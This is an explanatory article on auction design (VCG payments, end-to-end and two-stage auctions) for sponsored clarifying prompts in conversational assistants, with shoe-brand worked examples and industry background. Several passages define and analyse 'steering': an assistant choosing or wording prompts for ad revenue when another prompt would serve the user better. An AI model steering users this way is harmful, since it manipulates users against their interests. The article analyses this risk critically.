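# Can truthful (VCG) payment rules stop an AI assistant from steering users toward sponsored clarifying prompts?

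## What is a sponsored clarifying prompt, and what does a truthful auction promise?

When a user asks a conversational assistant about "running shoes", the assistant cannot tell whether this person runs on trails or on roads, or has ever run at all. It can give some general advice and put a line underneath for the user to click: "I am looking for trail running shoes." A line like this is a clarifying prompt, a suggested question or reply that helps the assistant find out what the user is after. It is a sponsored clarifying prompt if the assistant selects it at least partly for its advertising value. (The word "assistant" covers both the conversational system and the company that runs it and collects the ad revenue.)

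Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025), in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, use the running-shoes exchange to pose an auction design problem. If advertisers can pay to have a prompt shown, which prompt should the assistant show, and what should each advertiser pay? Their preferred answer relies on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, a pricing rule under which each bidder does best by reporting honestly what each outcome is worth to it. But the assistant picks the prompt and is not a bidder, so it is much less clear that these payments keep it from putting its own revenue ahead of what the user needs.

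The choice of prompt matters to advertisers because of what the user's response reveals. An advertiser's base value is what one conversion (a click or a sale) brings in, and its conversion rate is the chance that showing the ad leads to a conversion. Multiplying the two gives the advertiser's effective value, which is what the ad slot is worth to it. The user's response to a prompt changes the conversion rate but not the base value. If the user clicks the trail line, the rate rises for a maker of trail shoes and drops to almost nothing for a maker of road shoes. If the user ignores the line, the rates move the other way, because ignoring it is also a signal.

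Now suppose the assistant had asked "Are you a beginner runner?" instead. The same user with the same plans would have landed in a different group, and the slot would have been valuable to different firms. The ad auction starts from what the prompt reveals, so whoever chooses the prompt has substantial influence over which ad is shown.

### What companies sell so far

Perplexity, a start-up that answers questions using web search, was among the first to sell prompts of this kind. It told S&P Global (2024) in May 2024 that brands would be able to sponsor the follow-up questions it suggests, and it launched the format in the United States that November. One sponsored question read "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?", according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions*. Indeed, a job site, was one of the first advertisers. The question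 carried a label, and Perplexity rather than the brand generated the answer, according to Search Engine Land's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*.

Perplexity began phasing out ads at the end of 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Goodwin's *Perplexity stops testing advertising* adds that the company has no plans to bring them back. Executives said they feared that users who see ads, even labelled ones, would start to second-guess the answers. They did not say that ads had distorted any answers.

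Amazon, by contrast, introduced sponsored prompts as an open beta in November 2025, then made them generally available in the United States and charged for them under advertisers' ordinary cost-per-click bids. PPC Land's *Amazon's AI shopping prompts are now billable* dates the first charges to 25 March 2026. Software generates the questions from product pages, and advertisers can pause prompts they dislike. Amazon gives the example "What hair types is this best for?" in its announcement that the prompts will also run inside display ads on other companies' sites. They also appear in Alexa for Shopping, a shopping assistant that Amazon says lets advertisers be "part of the conversation". According to Intentwise's *Explained*, a guide for Amazon sellers, a shopper who clicks on a prompt sees a generated response, then the ad with a button that adds the product to the cart.

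The business may still be tiny, though the evidence here comes from a single seller. EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon's AI* cites one midsized seller that got 88 clicks from these prompts in a period when all its Amazon ads together got 500,000. Many of Amazon's prompts also clarify less than the running-shoes line does. A click on the hair question shows interest in one particular bottle, whereas a click on the trail line separates two kinds of runner, whom different sellers want to reach.

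Google sells a different kind of ad in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Google's *Ads in AI Mode* describes these ads as labelled and integrated into the generated responses. In May, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of further formats. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that on 28 October Google introduced "multiturn ads" in the United States and expanded AI Mode ads to countries including Australia, Canada and India. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of a user who searches for a laptop, then narrows the search to models under $1,000, and sees ads at that second step too.

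The trade journalist Barry Schwartz tried the format on 6 November and found ads as far down as the fourth follow-up query (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*). *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes the session. Schwartz asked which foldable phone to get. AI Mode listed five, compared them, and asked, among other things, "Are you currently using an iPhone or an Android?" Schwartz said he liked iPhones and asked whether the new folding iPhone needs a case. AI Mode recommended one and showed a second row of sponsored products under its answer, starting with a leather case for that phone.

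ChatGPT also has ads, which OpenAI began testing at the start of 2026. KESQ's *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as paid messages inside conversations. Rijo (2026), in *Adthena*, reports that the weekly number of ChatGPT advertisers rose from 7,306 to 12,075. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*, already treats the product as a competitor for advertising budgets, though visits from its ads earned less in early data.

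With Perplexity and Amazon, advertisers pay for the question itself. In Google's multiturn format, the ad follows a question that, as far as outsiders can see, no advertiser paid for. ChatGPT's ads look closer to Google's model than to Amazon's. Nothing in Schwartz's session suggests that Google chose the iPhone-or-Android question for its advertising value, and a phone shop clerk might well ask it too. But the question did sort the user into the group of people who buy iPhone accessories, and a company whose assistant earns money from ads on the next turn has a reason to favor questions that sort users profitably. If the company chooses a question for that reason, the question is also a sponsored clarifying prompt, even though no advertiser bought it and it carries no label.

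Web search offers a partial precedent. Bhawalkar and colleagues point out that most popular search engines have policies against letting bids or ad revenue influence the queries they suggest. They also name an exception, a Google product that lets publishers consider revenue when optimising the suggested searches on their web pages, although Google's policies still require that user experience comes first.

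### The second-price auction

The simplest case has a single ad slot and no prompt. Three advertisers, A, B and C, value the slot at 10, 7 and 4 dollars. If the winner had to pay its own bid, A would not bid 10, because winning at that price would leave it no profit. It would try to bid slightly more than B, so it would have to guess B's bid, and B would have to guess A's.

In 1961, the economist William Vickrey analysed a different rule, the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With honest bids of 10, 7 and 4, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

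A can't do better by lying. If it bids 15 or 8 instead of 10, it still wins and pays 7. If it bids 6, B wins and A misses out on a gain of 3. B can't do better by lying either. A bid of 9 loses, just as an honest bid of 7 does. A bid of 11 wins, but B then pays A's bid of 10 for something it values at 7. C would also have to outbid A to win, and would lose 6 by doing so.

Let *r* be the highest bid among a bidder's rivals and *v* the bidder's own value. The bidder can either buy the slot at price *r* or go without, and its bid only determines which. It gains from buying if *v* is greater than *r* and loses from buying if *v* is smaller. Bidding exactly *v* wins the slot in the first case and not in the second. This holds for every possible *r*, so the bidder doesn't need to predict what its rivals will bid or whether they will bid sensibly. Economists call a strategy that is best whatever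 the others do a dominant strategy. An auction is truthful if reporting one's true value is a dominant strategy for every bidder.

### VCG: the same idea for shared outcomes

Unlike an item sold to one advertiser, a prompt affects all of them through what the user's response reveals. When the assistant shows the trail prompt, some advertisers would have preferred a different question. VCG extends Vickrey's idea to choices like this one, where a single outcome affects all the bidders.

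Let $X$ be the set of possible outcomes. Bidder $i$ has a true value $v_i(x)$ for each outcome $x$ and submits a report $b_i(x)$, which may or may not be honest. The operator picks the outcome with the highest total reported value:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} \sum_i b_i(x)$$

Bidder $i$ then pays

$$p_i = \max_{x \in X} \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x^*)$$

The first term is the highest total reported value the other bidders could have had if $i$ had not taken part. The second is their total reported value from the outcome the operator chose. The difference is the loss that $i$'s presence causes the others, which economists call an externality. A bidder whose report does not change the outcome pays nothing.

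To see why honesty is best, write out what bidder $i$ gains after payment:

$$v_i(x^*) - p_i = \Big[ v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x^*) \Big] - \max_{x \in X} \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x)$$

The last term depends only on the other bidders' reports, so $i$ cannot change it. Bidder $i$ therefore wants the operator to choose the outcome that maximises the bracket, which is $i$'s true value plus everyone else's reported value. The operator maximises $b_i(x)$ plus everyone else's reported value. If $i$ reports $b_i = v_i$, these two sums are the same, so the operator picks the outcome that is best for $i$. A false report cannot improve the outcome for $i$ and may make it worse. The proof does not assume that the other bidders are honest.

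The second-price auction is a special case of VCG. The possible outcomes are that A, B or C gets the slot. Without A, the others could have had a total value of 7, but with A they get 0, so A pays 7. B and C pay nothing because their presence doesn't change the outcome.

In an example with a shared outcome, a town council will put one bus stop at the north end, middle or south end of a shopping street. Three shopkeepers value the extra trade from each location as follows.

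| | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Florist | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Grocer | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 14 | 12 |

The middle has the highest total, although it is none of the three shopkeepers' first choice. Without the baker, the stop would have gone to the south end, which is worth 12 to the florist and the grocer together, while the middle is worth 8 to them. The baker therefore pays the difference of 4 and comes out 2 ahead, since the middle stop is worth 6 to the bakery. Without the florist, the north end would have won with 11, and the other two get 10 from the middle, so the florist pays 1. Without the grocer, the middle would still have won, so the grocer pays nothing.

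A business that lies to get the outcome it prefers raises its payment by more than the improvement is worth to it. If the baker claims that the north end is worth 20, the stop moves north. But the florist and the grocer together now get 2 instead of 12, so the baker pays 10 for a stop that is really worth 9 to it. The florist can move the stop south by reporting 10 for the south end. It then pays 6 for something worth 7 and gains 1, but an honest report would have gained it 3.

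### Advertisers, assistant and user

The bus passengers do not appear in the table. The council adds up only the shopkeepers' reports, so its result would be the same even if most of the passengers lived at the south end and one of them walked with a stick.

The user of an assistant is in the same position as the passengers. Three parties have a stake in a sponsored clarifying prompt: the advertisers, the company that runs the assistant, and the user. Only the advertisers submit reports. Each advertiser wants to maximise its effective value minus its payment. VCG maximises advertiser welfare, the total value advertisers get from the outcome before payments, and in the model of Bhawalkar and colleagues this is also the assistant's goal. A real company also wants high payments, and it wants users to come back, which is presumably why Perplexity gave up its ads. The user wants to find the right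 shoes without too many detours, or to learn that the old pair will do for another year. But the user has no payoff in the model, which treats what the user wants as a "state of nature", a fact about the world that the prompt helps to uncover.

Often this does no harm, since a good question can serve all three parties. A trail runner who clicks on the trail line doesn't have to read about road shoes, and the maker of trail shoes reaches a likely customer. Bhawalkar and colleagues expect sponsored prompts to "produce better outcomes for the users, advertisers and platform". That seems right when the most informative question for advertisers is also the most useful one for the user, but sometimes the two questions differ. Suppose this user has a sore knee, and the most useful question is whether running hurts. If no advertiser in the auction sells anything that depends on the answer, the question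 won't raise anyone's bid, and the trail line wins.

Steering means choosing or wording a prompt to increase the assistant's revenue when another prompt would serve the user better. A paid prompt is not steering if it is the most useful one available, and neither is a badly chosen prompt that earns the assistant nothing. Wording matters because small changes can exclude alternatives. Intentwise imagines a shopper who is looking at televisions and sees the suggestion "Which Samsung TVs are good for gaming?" A shopper who has already settled on Samsung loses nothing, but one who hasn't would have learned more from the same question without the brand name. Bhawalkar and colleagues write in a footnote that letting advertisers' interests steer a conversation "should be done with utmost care to ensure high user quality".

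"Truthful" describes only the bidders' reports. It does not mean that the prompt is fair, that the answer behind it is accurate, or that the assistant follows its announced rules. The proof above assumes that the operator adds up the reports and picks the largest total, and Bhawalkar and colleagues likewise assume that the platform commits to its rules in advance. If an assistant lets a VCG auction choose the prompt because the auction brings in money, it will show the trail line and so steer the user with the sore knee, even though every advertiser reports its value honestly and the assistant follows its own rules.

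## How can VCG choose the question as well as the ad?

The council in the bus-stop example had three locations to compare. An assistant has a longer list, because the best ad depends on how the user responds to the question. Bhawalkar and colleagues deal with this by treating a whole plan as one outcome. A plan consists of a question and, for each possible response, the advertiser that then gets the ad slot. With two questions, two responses and two advertisers there are eight plans, and the assistant can rank them as the council ranked the bus stops. An auction that settles both the prompt and the ad in this way, from a single bid per advertiser, is an end-to-end auction. (Auctioning the prompt first and the ad afterwards sounds simpler, but it can waste most of the value.)

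Most auctions researchers have proposed for chatbots sell a place in the answer. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, sort commercial influence into four tiers: product mentions, content framing, "behavioral redirection" and the slow shaping of preferences. They count suggested follow-up queries as redirection, and they knew of no formal auction framework focused on choosing where to redirect users. Bhawalkar and colleagues' model, which came out five months earlier, appears to be such a framework.

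### The model

A user arrives with an intent $\theta$ that neither the assistant nor the advertisers can see, though everyone knows how common each intent is among users. There are $n$ advertisers competing for one ad slot. Advertiser $i$ has a base value $v_i$, which only it knows, and a conversion rate $\alpha_i(\theta)$ for each intent, which everyone knows.

The assistant can ask any one of $k$ questions. If it asks question $\ell$, a user with intent $\theta$ gives response $\sigma$ with some probability, and these probabilities are public too. The response may be a click or no click, though the model also allows questions with more than two answers. Everyone sees the response and works out how likely each intent now is. Advertiser $i$'s conversion rate becomes an average over the intents, weighted by these new probabilities:

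$$\alpha_i(\ell,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_i(\theta) \mid \ell, \sigma\big]$$

Its effective value is $v_i \cdot \alpha_i(\ell,\sigma)$.

Since the base values are the only secret, each advertiser has to report only one number. The shopkeepers had to put a value on every location, but here the assistant can calculate each plan's value to an advertiser by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the number of conversions the plan would bring it on average.

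### The auction, step by step

1. Each advertiser submits a bid $b_i$, its reported value for one conversion, before any question appears.

2. For every question, the assistant calculates the advertiser welfare it could expect if it asked that question and then gave the slot to the best advertiser for each response. It asks the question with the highest figure:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell} \; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \mid \ell}\Big[\max_j \, b_j\,\alpha_j(\ell,\sigma)\Big]$$

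3. The user responds, and the assistant and the advertisers all see the signal $\sigma$.

4. The assistant gives the slot to the advertiser with the highest reported effective value, $b_j\,\alpha_j(\ell^*,\sigma)$. Nobody bids again.

5. Each advertiser pays the loss that its presence causes the others. Let $q_j(\sigma)$ be 1 if advertiser $j$ gets the slot after response $\sigma$, and 0 if it doesn't. Advertiser $i$'s expected payment is

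$$p_i = \max_{\ell} \, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \mid \ell}\Big[\max_{j \neq i} b_j\,\alpha_j(\ell,\sigma)\Big] \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \mid \ell^*}\Big[\sum_{j \neq i} b_j\,\alpha_j(\ell^*,\sigma)\,q_j(\sigma)\Big]$$

Step 2 takes the maximum for each response before averaging, because the assistant picks the ad after it has seen the response. A question therefore scores well if different responses lead to different winning advertisers, each with a high effective value. If the same advertiser would win whatever the user did, the question scores no better than asking nothing, which is why the question about the sore knee loses.

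### The running-shoes example

Bhawalkar and colleagues work through a case with two advertisers, here called the trail brand and the road brand, whose base values are 50 and 30. Before the assistant asks a question, each has a conversion rate of 0.3, so the slot is worth 15 to the trail brand and 9 to the road brand.

The assistant can ask about terrain, which splits users evenly, or ask a more targeted question, which only a quarter of users click. Those who click are very likely to buy from the trail brand.

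| Question and response | Chance | Trail brand: rate | Trail brand: effective value | Road brand: rate | Road brand: effective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain, click | 1/2 | 0.6 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrain, no click | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Targeted, click | 1/4 | 0.9 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted, no click | 3/4 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.4 | 12 |

With honest bids, the expected advertiser welfare from the terrain question is

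$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 30 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 18 = 24$$

and from the targeted question it is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 45 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 12 = 20.25$$

Asking nothing and showing the trail brand's ad would give 15. So the assistant asks about terrain, then shows the trail brand's ad if the user clicks and the road brand's otherwise. The targeted question has the highest single figure in the table, 45, but three in four users don't click it, and the best match for them is worth only 12.

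The trail brand pays whatever its presence in the auction makes the road brand lose. Without the trail brand, the road brand would expect 9 from either the terrain question (half of 18) or the targeted one (three quarters of 12). With the trail brand present, the road brand still expects 9 because it gets the slot whenever the user doesn't click, so the trail brand pays nothing.

If the road brand were absent instead, the trail brand would expect 15 from either question (half of 30 from the terrain question, or a quarter of 45 plus three quarters of 5 from the targeted one). It already expects 15 with the road brand present, so the road brand pays nothing either. The assistant therefore collects none of the 24 in expected value it has created, whereas the targeted question would have earned it some revenue.

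This is a familiar oddity of VCG. Brown University's lecture notes *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025) point out that the rule can give goods to bidders who value them and still raise no revenue. Here the two brands never want the same user after the user responds, so neither takes anything from the other.

### Why honest bids are still best

The proof for the shopping street needs only a small change. Advertiser $i$'s expected gain is the value it gets from the plan minus its payment, which comes to

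$$U_i = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \mid \ell^*}\Big[v_i\,\alpha_i(\ell^*,\sigma)\,q_i(\sigma) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j\,\alpha_j(\ell^*,\sigma)\,q_j(\sigma)\Big] - W_{-i}$$

where $W_{-i}$ is the first term of the payment formula. As before, advertiser $i$'s bid does not enter this last term, and a bid of $v_i$ makes the assistant maximise exactly what the advertiser wants maximised.

A false bid could change the question, the ad, or both. The argument covers every case, because the assistant compares whole plans.

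The guarantee holds on average over the user's possible responses. After an unlucky response, an advertiser may wish the assistant had asked a different question, but it couldn't have foreseen that response when it bid. An honest advertiser also doesn't lose on average by taking part. Its expected gain equals the best expected total value with it minus the best expected total value without it, and adding an advertiser with a non-negative value can't lower the best total.

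### What an advertiser pays for

Bhawalkar and colleagues split the payment into a charge for changing the question and a charge for taking the slot. Let $SW_{-i}(\ell)$ be the welfare that the other advertisers would expect from question $\ell$ if they had the slot to themselves:

$$SW_{-i}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \mid \ell}\Big[\max_{j \neq i} b_j\,\alpha_j(\ell,\sigma)\Big]$$

The payment formula starts from the highest of these figures, $\max_\ell SW_{-i}(\ell)$, and subtracts what the others actually get. Consider what they get after a particular response to the chosen question $\ell^*$. If $i$ doesn't win the slot, the best of the others has it, and they lose nothing at this stage. If $i$ wins, they get zero, when the best of them could have had the second-highest effective value. On average, then, they get $SW_{-i}(\ell^*)$ minus the second-highest effective value in the cases where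 $i$ wins. Putting this into the payment formula gives

$$p_i = \underbrace{\max_{\ell} SW_{-i}(\ell) - SW_{-i}(\ell^*)}_{\text{first-stage externality}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\sigma \mid \ell^*}\Big[q_i(\sigma)\,\max_{j \neq i} b_j\,\alpha_j(\ell^*,\sigma)\Big]}_{\text{expected second price}}$$

The expected second price is what the advertiser would pay in an ordinary second-price auction held after the response. The first-stage externality is an additional charge for making the assistant ask a question that suits the other advertisers less well.

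With only two advertisers, the first-stage externality is always zero. Take out advertiser $i$, and a single rival $j$ is left. There is nobody for $j$ to compete with, so the maximum in $SW_{-i}(\ell)$ disappears:

$$SW_{-i}(\ell) = b_j \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \mid \ell}\big[\alpha_j(\ell,\sigma)\big] = b_j \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_j(\theta)\big]$$

The last expression does not contain $\ell$ because a question can raise the rival's conversion rate after one response only by lowering it after another, which leaves the average the same as before the question. The road brand's rate averages 0.3 under both the terrain question (half of 0.6) and the targeted one (three quarters of 0.4). Changing the question therefore neither helps nor harms a lone advertiser.

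In general, beliefs are a martingale, meaning that the expected belief after seeing the evidence equals the current belief. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives this as a basic property of Bayesian updating. *Ads in Conversations* (Banchio, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) uses it in a related model, where a platform learns about click rates as a conversation goes on.

### A third advertiser

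With three advertisers, the maximum no longer disappears, and the first-stage externality can be positive. We can see this by adding an all-terrain brand with a base value of 40 to the example. Its shoes suit both surfaces, so its conversion rate is 0.6 whatever the user says about terrain. After the targeted question, its rate is zero if the user clicks and 0.8 if not, which again averages 0.6. The effective values are now as follows.

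| Question and response | Chance | Trail brand | Road brand | All-terrain brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain, click | 1/2 | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Terrain, no click | 1/2 | 0 | 18 | 24 |
| Targeted, click | 1/4 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted, no click | 3/4 | 5 | 12 | 32 |

The terrain question is worth 27 (half of 30 plus half of 24) and the targeted question is worth 35.25 (a quarter of 45 plus three quarters of 32), so the assistant switches to the targeted question. It shows the trail brand's ad to users who click and the all-terrain brand's ad to everyone else.

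Without the all-terrain brand, the other two brands would have gotten a value of 24 from the terrain question. They could have gotten at most 20.25 from the targeted question, so the first-stage externality is 3.75. The all-terrain brand also wins the slot three times in four and pays the second-highest value, 12, each time, which adds an expected 9. Its expected total payment is 12.75, for an outcome worth 24 to it.

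Each part corresponds to one brand's loss. The trail brand used to expect 15 and now expects 11.25, because the new question identifies fewer of its customers. The road brand used to expect 9 and now gets nothing, because it has lost the slot. Both brands still pay zero.

The all-terrain brand can't get the same result for less by bidding lower. The targeted question brings it 0.6 conversions on average (three quarters of 0.8), so a payment of 12.75 comes to 21.25 per conversion, which is also the lowest bid at which the assistant would have switched to that question. If the brand bids less than 21.25, the assistant asks about terrain and the brand wins nothing. Any higher bid, even 100, leaves the outcome and the payment unchanged. The assistant could just as well charge 21.25 after each conversion, and then the brand would never pay for a user who didn't buy.

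VCG discourages an advertiser from lying on its own, but it doesn't prevent two from colluding. Suppose the all-terrain brand persuades the road brand to bid zero. The remaining rival, the trail brand, is indifferent between the questions, so the first-stage externality vanishes, and the second-highest value after no click drops from 12 to 5. The all-terrain brand's payment falls from 12.75 to 3.75. The road brand would have won nothing anyway, so any side payment below 9 leaves both better off. As Brown University notes, a bidder can also collude with itself by entering the auction under false names.

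### What the guarantee depends on

The assistant has to keep to its announced rules and aim for the highest advertiser welfare, even when this earns it nothing, as with the two shoe brands. Bhawalkar and colleagues leave revenue-maximising auctions to future work, along with systems that mix sponsored and unsponsored follow-up questions over several rounds. In their model, the assistant asks one question and fills one slot, and the interaction ends.

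Banchio and colleagues assume a weaker commitment, in which the platform fixes the type of auction but not when in the conversation to run it. Advertisers could perhaps verify the format afterwards, but hardly the timing. The platform then times the auction for revenue. The choice of question seems closer to timing than to format in how hard it is to verify, since an advertiser sees little of how the assistant arrived at it.

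The assistant also needs the conversion rates and response probabilities to compare the questions. Advertisers may well have information about their own rates that the assistant lacks. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in that case, rules based on reports alone cannot always both give the slot to the right advertiser and keep everyone honest.

Charging per click doesn't always solve the problem either, and the shoe figures fit one of their examples. Suppose the assistant has asked the targeted question, the user hasn't clicked, and each brand now reports its own conversion rate as well as its base value. The winner pays the rival's base value for each conversion. The true effective values are 5 and 12, so the road brand should win. But if the trail brand claims a rate of 0.9 instead of its true 0.1, it wins, earning 50 and paying 30 on each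 conversion. At its true rate, its expected gain is 2, compared with nothing if it had reported honestly.

Bergemann and colleagues' remedy is to let payments depend on data that arrives after the ad has run. When each advertiser has its own click rate, the platform also needs to estimate how the losing ads would have done. It has to get this estimate from other auctions, because the user never saw those ads. Each advertiser then does best by reporting honestly as long as the others do too, which is a weaker guarantee than the end-to-end auction's.

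A company with records of millions of clicks can probably estimate ordinary click rates well enough. The end-to-end auction needs many more estimates, one for every advertiser after every response to every question. If software writes new questions for each product or conversation, many of them will have no click history.

Estimation errors can also affect the bids. If the assistant estimates an advertiser's rates at twice their true level and charges for each showing of the ad, the advertiser does best by bidding half its base value. Charging per conversion fixes this, provided the estimate is off by the same factor after every question and response.

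Everyone also may not see the same signal. In *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (2021), the seller knows the click-through rates for each search and decides how much to disclose before the bidding. That seems to better describe a company that can read the whole conversation when its advertisers can't.

The proof assumes that each advertiser wants to maximize its value minus its payment. Many advertisers today use an autobidder, software that bids for them within a budget or a target cost per sale. An advertiser that wants as much value as its budget will buy has different incentives from those the proof assumes. Bhawalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider their auction a good fit for autobidders, and such software can easily submit one bid.

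*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) shows that such an advertiser can gain by lying to its own autobidder, even if every ad sells in a second-price auction. In the paper's example, two advertisers compete for ads on four search queries, which are worth 2.1, 40, 30 and 20 to one of them. If this advertiser reports its true budget of 20, there is an equilibrium in which it wins the first two queries, worth 42.1 in total, and pays 19.11. If it reports a budget of 10, it wins the first three, worth 72.1, and pays 10.

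The gain arises because the rival's budget is only 49. In the new equilibrium, the third and fourth queries together would cost the rival 50, so its autobidder buys only the fourth and bids low on everything, which makes the other three cheap. Alimohammadi and colleagues extend the result to any truthful auction that treats bidders symmetrically and whose outcome stays the same when every bid is multiplied by the same number. Scaling the bids this way also leaves the winning question and ad unchanged in the end-to-end auction. The theorem covers auctions for single queries, so it doesn't apply directly to the end-to-end auction, but it is hard to see why that auction would avoid the problem.

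In this model, the user only provides signals, and a question reveals the user's intent without changing it. Qiu and Mei instead treat suggested queries as interventions that change what the user does next, and therefore which products come up. For example, a shopper who sees a suggestion about Samsung televisions may start to think about Samsung.

Suppose the targeted question has an effect like this in the two-brand example. Among users who don't click, it raises the trail brand's conversion rate from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers the road brand's from 0.4 to 0.3. The brands' effective values for these users become 20 and 9. The targeted question is now worth 26.25 (a quarter of 45 plus three quarters of 20), more than the terrain question's 24, so the assistant asks it and shows everyone the trail brand's ad.

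Honest bids are still best, because the proof doesn't rely on the assumption that a question leaves the average conversion rate unchanged. The two-advertiser result does rely on that assumption, so it fails here. The trail brand pays a first-stage externality of 2.25 for a question that turned users away from its rival, plus an expected second price of 6.75. The total of 9 equals the road brand's loss, and it would be the same whether users were happy with their trail shoes or returned them a week later. The formulas don't enforce the care for users that Bhawalkar and colleagues urge, which would require a term for the user in the sum the assistant maximises.

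## What goes wrong when the prompt and the ad are auctioned separately?

With 5,000 ads, ten candidate questions and two possible responses to each, the end-to-end auction needs 100,000 conversion rates to choose one prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues explain in *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) that ad systems have to pick from thousands of ads within tens of milliseconds, and that their most accurate prediction models are too slow to score every ad even once. An assistant that auctions the prompt first and the ad afterwards needs conversion rates only for the response the user gave.

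A company may also already have an ad auction. ChatGPT selects its ads with a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI could keep that auction unchanged and add one for prompts before it. Bhawalkar and colleagues study such a design, with VCG payments in both auctions, and find that it can waste nearly all the value that a good question would create.

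### VCG twice

The separate auctions run as follows.

1. Each advertiser submits a bid for every question, stating what it would be worth to have that question asked.

2. The assistant adds up the bids and asks the question with the highest total. It charges each advertiser the loss that its bids cause the others, as the council did with the bus stop.

3. The user responds, and everyone sees the signal.

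4. The advertisers bid again, this time for the ad slot. The one with the highest effective value wins and pays the second-highest effective value.

A question is worth something to an advertiser only because of the profit it can expect in the ad auction that follows. For advertiser $i$ and question $\ell$, that expected profit is

$$R_i(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \mid \ell}\Big[\max\big\{0,\; v_i\,\alpha_i(\ell,\sigma) - \max_{j \neq i} v_j\,\alpha_j(\ell,\sigma)\big\}\Big]$$

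The zero covers the responses after which a rival wins the slot and advertiser $i$ pays nothing.

Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every advertiser to bid $R_i(\ell)$ for each question and its true base value for the slot, meaning that no advertiser can gain by changing its strategy alone. The ad auction is an ordinary second-price auction, so bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy there. Once everyone expects truthful bids in the ad auction, each question has a definite value to each advertiser, and the usual VCG proof also applies to the question auction, which runs first.

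This is a weaker guarantee than truthfulness, because the right bid for a question depends on what rivals will do later. It also depends on what the slot is worth to those rivals, which the advertiser doesn't know. In one of Bhawalkar and colleagues' illustrations, the trail brand bids 21 for the terrain question and 20 for the targeted one, while the road brand bids 9 and 12. The targeted question wins by 32 to 30, and the road brand pays 1 because its bids changed the result. But its expected profit from the targeted question is only 5.25, compared with 9 from the terrain question.

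Such mistakes are easy to make in a conversation, because a question about trails is worth a different amount once the user has mentioned ten years of running, and a bid on the question alone can't reflect that.

### Profit is not value

Suppose all the advertisers get their sums right. After each response, only the winner makes a profit, and its profit is the highest effective value minus the second-highest. Adding up the bids for a question therefore gives

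$$\sum_i R_i(\ell) = W(\ell) - P(\ell)$$

where $W(\ell)$ is the expected advertiser welfare from the question and $P(\ell)$ is the expected price of the ad slot afterwards. The assistant should pick the question with the highest $W(\ell)$, but the first auction picks the one with the highest $W(\ell) - P(\ell)$. The price isn't wasted, since it goes from the winner to the assistant. It just doesn't appear in anybody's bid. A question that makes several advertisers compete hard for the slot has a high $P(\ell)$, so the first auction undervalues it.

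In the example of the three shoe brands, the all-terrain brand's slot is worth 24 whatever the user says about terrain. Suppose the alternative to the terrain question is "Would you like to see more shoes?" Trail runners and road runners click this prompt equally often, so a click doesn't show which terrain the user runs on.

| | Trail brand's bid | Road brand's bid | All-terrain brand's bid | Total bids | Expected ad price | Welfare |
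|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| More shoes | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 24 |

After the terrain question, the winner always has a close rival. If the user clicks, the trail brand beats the all-terrain brand by 30 to 24. If not, the all-terrain brand beats the road brand by 24 to 18. Each outcome happens half the time and leaves the winner with 6, so the brands' expected gains total 6. After the empty question, the all-terrain brand always beats the trail brand by 24 to 15 and keeps 9. The empty question therefore gets the higher total, although it creates less value.

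The assistant could correct the totals by adding the expected ad price to each one, which would turn $W(\ell) - P(\ell)$ back into $W(\ell)$. But it would have to estimate those prices from earlier auctions, because the advertisers haven't yet reported their base values. If it asks for the base values first, it may as well run the end-to-end auction.

With only two advertisers, this problem can't arise. The winner's profit is then the higher effective value minus the lower one, which equals twice the higher value minus the sum of both. A question can't change either advertiser's average conversion rate in this model, so the expected sum is the same for every question, and

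$$R_1(\ell) + R_2(\ell) = 2\,W(\ell) - \text{constant}$$

The question with the highest total profit is therefore also the one with the highest welfare. For the trail and road brands, the constant is 24 (15 plus 9). The terrain question has a total profit of 24 and welfare of 24, while the targeted question has a total profit of 16.5 and welfare of 20.25. The two rankings can differ only if there is a third advertiser, because the second-highest value may then belong to different firms after different responses.

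### Thirty advertisers and a useless question

The shoe brands lose 3 out of 27. Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that the share lost can be arbitrarily close to 100%. One example of their construction has thirty advertisers, each with a base value of $1, and thirty equally common kinds of user.

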